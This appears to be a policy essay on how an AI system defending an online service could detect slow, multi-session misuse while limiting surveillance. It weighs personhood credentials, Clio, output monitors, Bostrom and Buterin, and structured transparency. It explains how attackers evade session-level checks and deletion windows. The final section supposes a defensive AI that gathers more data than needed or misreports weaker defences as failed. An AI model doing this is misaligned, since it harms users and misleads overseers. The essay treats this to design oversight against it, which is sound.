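In the baking school example, the four sessions contained one, one, one and two parts of the secret recipe. A school that scored one point per part would give the user 5 points and, if the limit were 4, stop them from returning. Scoring can catch some slow attacks this way, but it works less well than Magnet's checklist, which ignores repeats. A forgetful person who asked about the sponge on four separate visits would also be locked out, because the school couldn't tell that the same person had asked before.

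### One credential per person

All these designs fail if an attacker can collect credentials as easily as email addresses. In 2024 Steven Adler and many colleagues proposed *personhood credentials*, which prove that their holder is a real person without revealing which one. The two main requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that services can't trace a person from one site to another, even if they work with the issuer.

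A personhood credential could do nearly everything the defensive AI would use a passport check for. It could give its holder a different pseudonym on each site, which would stay the same on every visit. A service could then link a user's sessions, run Magnet on them, and ban the pseudonym. The banned user couldn't return under a new one until the issuer replaced the credential.

But the issuer still has to confirm that each applicant is a real person who hasn't applied before. It might check government records or scan part of the body, as Worldcoin does with irises. If one issuer checks identity instead of every service, fewer places hold copies of people's documents, but the issuer becomes a more attractive target. The issuer also gains power, since anyone it refuses may lose access to many services. Adler and colleagues recognise these dangers and favour several issuers, though an applicant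 might then get a credential from each.

People can also rent out their credentials. If 24,000 people would each do so for $20, a distillation campaign on the scale that Anthropic described would cost $480,000 in credentials, which a rich company could afford but a lone fraudster probably couldn't. Because the pseudonyms can't be compared across sites, a user banned by one AI company can start afresh with another.

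### Studying the crowd, or the model

Some questions about misuse don't concern any particular user. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, lets staff find out what people do with Claude without reading their conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and the model checks the descriptions for anything that might identify someone. Staff see a description such as "writing advertising copy for small businesses" instead of the conversations themselves.

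Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. A group description can reveal such a campaign, and the company might respond by changing the model, but to ban the spammers its staff had to identify the individual accounts in the group. Clio's minimum group size also hides rare behaviour. If Clio showed only groups of at least 200 accounts, the 100 attackers on the service could all be doing the same thing without appearing as a group of their own.

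A defender can also monitor the AI model's outputs and ignore what the user wrote. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human friends. Isak and Dressman, who worked on that study, also developed Magnet, which likewise reads only outputs.

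Researchers had language models label about 47,000 AI responses, trained a simple classifier on those labels, and sent the responses it flagged to a language model for a second check. On responses labelled by a person, the two stages together reached an average precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 76 per cent. On WildChat, the classifier cut the number of calls to the language model by 97 per cent.

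The study is about psychological harm, not attacks, although one of the eight behaviours, helping a user spy on someone or get at their private information, is close to an attack. As with Magnet, its precision would be lower on a live service.

Response monitoring is attractive for a defensive AI because it can point to a fix in the model itself. If the monitor finds that a model keeps writing web pages that steal passwords, the company can correct the model for everyone. This is hardening in the plain sense, and it requires no record of who asked for the pages. But monitoring only responses protects privacy less than it seems to, because answers often repeat details from the question, such as a user's diabetes. To catch an attack spread over many sessions, the monitor also still has to link the responses that went to the same user.

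### Appeals

Privacy makes mistakes harder to correct. When OpenAI restricts a customer because of an alert, its staff know only the alert's type and severity. The customer can look up the conversation and choose to share it. To clear itself, an innocent customer may have to hand over the text that the system was supposed to keep private, and a law firm might prefer to accept the restriction.

A person using an anonymous credential is in a worse position to contest a ban, because she has to admit that the blacklisted ticket was hers, which connects her to that visit. If the service had deleted the record to protect her, neither side could show what happened. A reasonable compromise would be for the service to keep an encrypted copy until the appeal period ends and let the user decide whether to unlock it. This protects innocent users well, and attackers would decline to unlock theirs.

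### Which rungs these designs replace

A service can limit, slow or ban a user without the fifth rung, a named person. It can use a pseudonym that is hard to replace, provided that an issuer has checked that each person gets only one. The service itself never needs to see a passport. Arrests and most checks on qualifications still require a name.

The designs on the fourth rung do more to remove staff access to behavioural profiles than to remove the profiles themselves. Monitoring inside an enclave still requires a record of what each user has done. The scoring credential is the exception because it keeps the link between sessions on the user's device, but it only allows points to be added up, not interpreted together.

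The third rung, linking a user's actions, is the hardest to remove. Token limits can replace a login counter when the danger is sheer volume. But when a slow attack is made of harmless-looking steps, some program still has to connect them, and the defender can at best choose where that program runs and who can read the result. If the 100 attackers work that way, the service could replace a million passport scans with pseudonyms and stop its staff from reading conversations, but it would still have to link the sessions of 999,900 innocent people.

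## Should an AI with a defensive mandate be allowed to watch people at all?

A defender who can catch slow attackers only by linking everyone's sessions could decide that this surveillance isn't justified and let some attacks succeed. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much damage those attacks could do and who would control the records. Writers on technology and security disagree about both.

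### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could remove all the glass and metal from circulation.

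Bostrom's argument for surveillance depends on several conditions. The technology must be so destructive and so easy to use that a few individuals would probably devastate civilisation, for example by killing 15 per cent of the world's population. Its ingredients must be too common to restrict. Some people must also be willing to use it at high cost to themselves, so the threat of punishment doesn't stop them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight.

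To show what stopping nearly all of them might take, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and staff review anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The software has since become more realistic. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) notes that AI can now answer questions about video footage asked in ordinary language.

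But better software doesn't remove the base-rate problem. People in the apocalyptic residual would be about 100 times rarer than the attackers on the service with one million accounts. At Magnet's test rates, about one flag in 48,000 would be correct. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A detector would have to be far more accurate than Magnet to reach even that ratio.

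He doesn't claim to have shown that such a system would be desirable. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, and warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. His argument provides a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this reading.

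Another essay there, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If one person in a billion did, there would be about eight in the world. Such a small number makes a disaster less likely, but eight might be enough if a bomb could be made from glass and metal. The condition about ingredients seems easier to dispute, since most dangerous technologies still need something a seller can refuse to supply.

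Timing is a harder problem because a surveillance system takes years to build, while the warning could come only hours or days before an attack. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle". He replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from being built in a panic.

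None of this supports profiling how people type on an ordinary online service, because stolen passwords and fake clicks don't threaten civilisation. Even in biology, Bostrom suggests that a cautious government might start with narrower measures. It could require suppliers to check their customers, expand background checks in certain laboratories, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it.

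### Buterin's distrust of the watchers

Buterin worries more about who would run such a system. In *My techno-optimism*, he objects to plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hope they will use it well. Earlier dictators couldn't pay attention to everyone at once, but AI may remove that limit. He fears the tools that let 500 OpenAI employees serve over 100 million customers could also let a political elite of 500 control a country. For example, a government could allow a protest to go ahead and quietly pursue the participants afterwards.

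He also thinks groups are bad at deciding whom to punish. When he proposed letting donors in a cryptocurrency funding scheme pay to reduce a project's grant, many people hated the idea. Good defences make some of these decisions unnecessary. Faster vaccines, for instance, leave less reason to punish people who spread a disease. He also favours filtering air and testing wastewater for pathogens. Wastewater tests can reveal an outbreak in a city without identifying anyone who is ill.

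Buterin once hoped that cryptography would keep the online world private even if cameras filled the physical one. Bostrom's tags would prevent that, since they could film every screen and keyboard. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", systems meant to provide safety without taking away people's freedom.

This approach offers little protection against an insider or a fraudster who uses a service as designed. Buterin accepts that defensive technology doesn't work in every field. He also notes that someone can already order a genetic sequence and receive it within five days, and that nobody may be able to trace an engineered plague to its maker. Clean air would slow such a plague, but the first victims would already be infected.

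### Learning one fact without the rest

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) argue that the conflict between useful information and privacy is often less severe than it looks. They define *structured transparency* as enforcing agreed rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. The secret ballot, an old example, gives the public the result without revealing how anyone voted.

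The idea has five components, which Trask and colleagues illustrate with a letter. The last column of the table extends their example to a defensive AI.

| Component | What it ensures | In a letter | In a misuse monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without seeing it | The envelope | Software searches encrypted conversations |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out the hidden information from the result | The writer leaves out private details | An alert gives the type of attack but no text |
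| Input verification | The information comes from a trusted source | The signature | Nobody has planted false records |
| Output verification | The processing followed the rules | The wax seal | An auditor confirms that only the approved search ran |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use without authority | A safe that only the recipient can open | Two independent bodies must approve any new search |

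Trask and colleagues want to solve three problems with ordinary information sharing. Someone who receives a copy of the data can do what they like with it. Facts also come in bundles, so a driver who shows a licence to prove her age reveals the other details on it. Finally, an inspector who checks for misuse has to see the data and could then misuse it. Cryptography can help a great deal with bundling and inspection, but Trask and colleagues accept that nothing fully solves the copying problem.

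They also call their tools "morally agnostic". A company could analyse perfectly encrypted data about people's behaviour and still use the results to manipulate them. Narula (2025) raises the related objection that an authoritarian government can deny digital credentials to some citizens, and a platform can use them to exclude certain kinds of people.

How well the rules work depends on the institutions that enforce them. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists failures in fairly liberal democracies. Dutch authorities secretly scored people for welfare fraud with a system called SyRI. British and French laws allowed bulk interception while oversight bodies could not inspect the raw data. The paper describes a "security exception", in which governments bypass ordinary rights and democratic processes whenever security is at stake. The same exception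 could easily cover a defensive AI, since its whole purpose is security.

The list doesn't show how often oversight fails, because it leaves out systems that stayed within their limits. A Dutch court also stopped SyRI in 2020, although the system had already scored people. Barez and colleagues propose stronger privacy technology, explanations of automated decisions that courts can test, and tools such as face scrambling that let people resist surveillance. They acknowledge that encryption can't stop a government from forcing people to install cameras. Scrambling tools would also help some criminals avoid detection.

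### Three ways to write the mandate

None of these writers drafts instructions for a defensive AI. The three rules below were written for this report so that they can be compared, and the table shows which parts have an outside source.

| Rule | What the AI may do | Borrowed idea | New element |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-data rule | Change the system, and judge single events that it then discards | Buterin's preference for defences that don't require deciding who is dangerous | A complete ban on keeping records about people |
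| Linking rule | Link events under a random label if tests show that a lower rung fails, and delete them by a fixed date | The necessity test and storage limits in EU law | Proof of failure before each step up the ladder |
| Named-case rule | Do everything the linking rule allows, and learn a name if a human approves that case | Court warrants, and Bostrom's suggestion that several independent parties must approve surveillance | Separate approval for each person a private company's AI identifies |

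Suppose a thief persuades a hospital's help desk to enrol the thief's phone on a nurse's account. Under the no-data rule, the AI could introduce passkeys and limit what each account can open, which would stop most password thieves. It would miss this thief because the login is valid and nurses are allowed to read patient files. The rule is also impractical here because US health privacy regulations require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data. Those records protect patients from staff who look at files without a good reason.

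Under the linking rule, the AI could detect that the nurse's account had opened 400 files in an hour on a ward with 30 patients. The main risk is a false alarm, because a nurse called to an emergency also opens unfamiliar files. If each employee logs in once a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of logins, it will interrupt about five people a day. An extra login step would take them a few seconds, but locking them out could delay treatment. The named-case rule adds little protection, because the hospital already has a staff list. It could do harm if someone had to wait for approval before phoning the nurse to warn her that a thief was using her account.

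**A customer who misuses a model over several weeks** poses the same problem as the 100 attackers on the service. Under the no-data rule, the model can refuse openly harmful requests, and a detector can judge each session separately. At the rates in Isak and Dressman's test, linking sessions with Magnet would catch about 30 more of the attackers but also flag about 17,900 more innocent users, or nearly 600 for each additional attacker. The ratio is very rough, but it is a reason to respond mildly to flags.

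Deleting entries on a schedule can also let slow attackers avoid detection. In the baking school example, suppose the user waits three weeks between sessions and the school deletes its entries after 30 days. The school will never hold more than three of the five recipe components at once, so it won't flag the user. Keeping entries longer would catch slower attackers but expose everyone's history for longer. The service could reduce that exposure by keeping only Magnet's ones and zeros and deleting the conversations sooner.

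If the evidence points to violence, someone has to decide whether to identify the user and call the police. The named-case rule gives that decision to a human, who may still get it wrong. OpenAI's staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and decided not to report it.

Suppose the service receives a credible tip that one of its million users plans to release a pathogen within ten days. Under the no-data rule, the AI can make the model refuse dangerous biology questions, but it can't find out who asked them last month. The service would have to pass on the tip and rely on DNA suppliers, the police and public health measures, which is too little if the attack could kill millions.

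The linking rule could leave the AI with useful records if their deletion dates have not passed. If the service had never collected any, ten days would leave little time to test whether a lower rung was enough. The AI could restrict a suspicious account, but the attacker may already have the instructions.

Only the named-case rule lets the AI help the police find the planner, but its protection depends on what the human approves. Suppose a detector finds the planner but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent users, or about 1,000 people. Approving all of those names at once would amount to a mass search, even if someone signed a separate form for each. A malicious person could also send a false tip to trigger such a search.

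Structured transparency could narrow the search. A DNA supplier and the service could run a joint encrypted computation that reveals only the flagged users who recently ordered suspicious sequences. If the two signs were independent and one user in 10,000 had placed such an order, the computation would probably reveal the planner and no innocent users. In practice, biologists would meet both criteria more often than other people, so investigators would still have to check each match. The design fails if the planner ordered under a different name or from a different supplier.

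Of the three cases, only the biological one comes close to meeting Bostrom's conditions. It justifies a narrow search for a specific threat, and perhaps permanent checks on people who buy dangerous materials, but not keeping a behavioural profile of every customer in case a tip arrives.

### Who decides that the data is necessary

Both the linking rule and the named-case rule depend on someone judging that less data would not be enough. The defensive AI is badly placed to make that judgement. If its operator scores it on how many attacks it stops, extra data can improve its score, while users are the ones harmed by a leak or a wrongful accusation. The AI also runs the defences that need less data, so it could set up passkeys poorly, even without intending to deceive, and then report that they had failed.

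The operator could have an outside team run the test by attacking the service with only the lower-rung defences switched on, then publishing how many attacks succeeded. If 47 of 50 simulated attacks failed, a person outside the security team could decide whether stopping the other three justified linking a million records. A second AI could check the evidence for less money, but a copy of the first might make the same mistakes.

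The AI also shouldn't be able to start collection or extend a deletion date by itself. A separate system could hold the encryption keys and destroy them on that date unless a human renewed the permission. Barez and colleagues want researchers to develop audit logs whose accuracy outsiders can verify cryptographically. These would let an auditor confirm what the AI had searched without reading anyone's conversations.

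These limits are hardest to keep in an emergency, because the people approving a search have little time and rely heavily on the AI's account of the danger. An operator could decide in advance who may approve an emergency search, require approval from two people who don't report to each other, and have the permission expire after 72 hours. An independent reviewer could then check whether the search had been necessary, and the service could tell innocent people that it had identified them.
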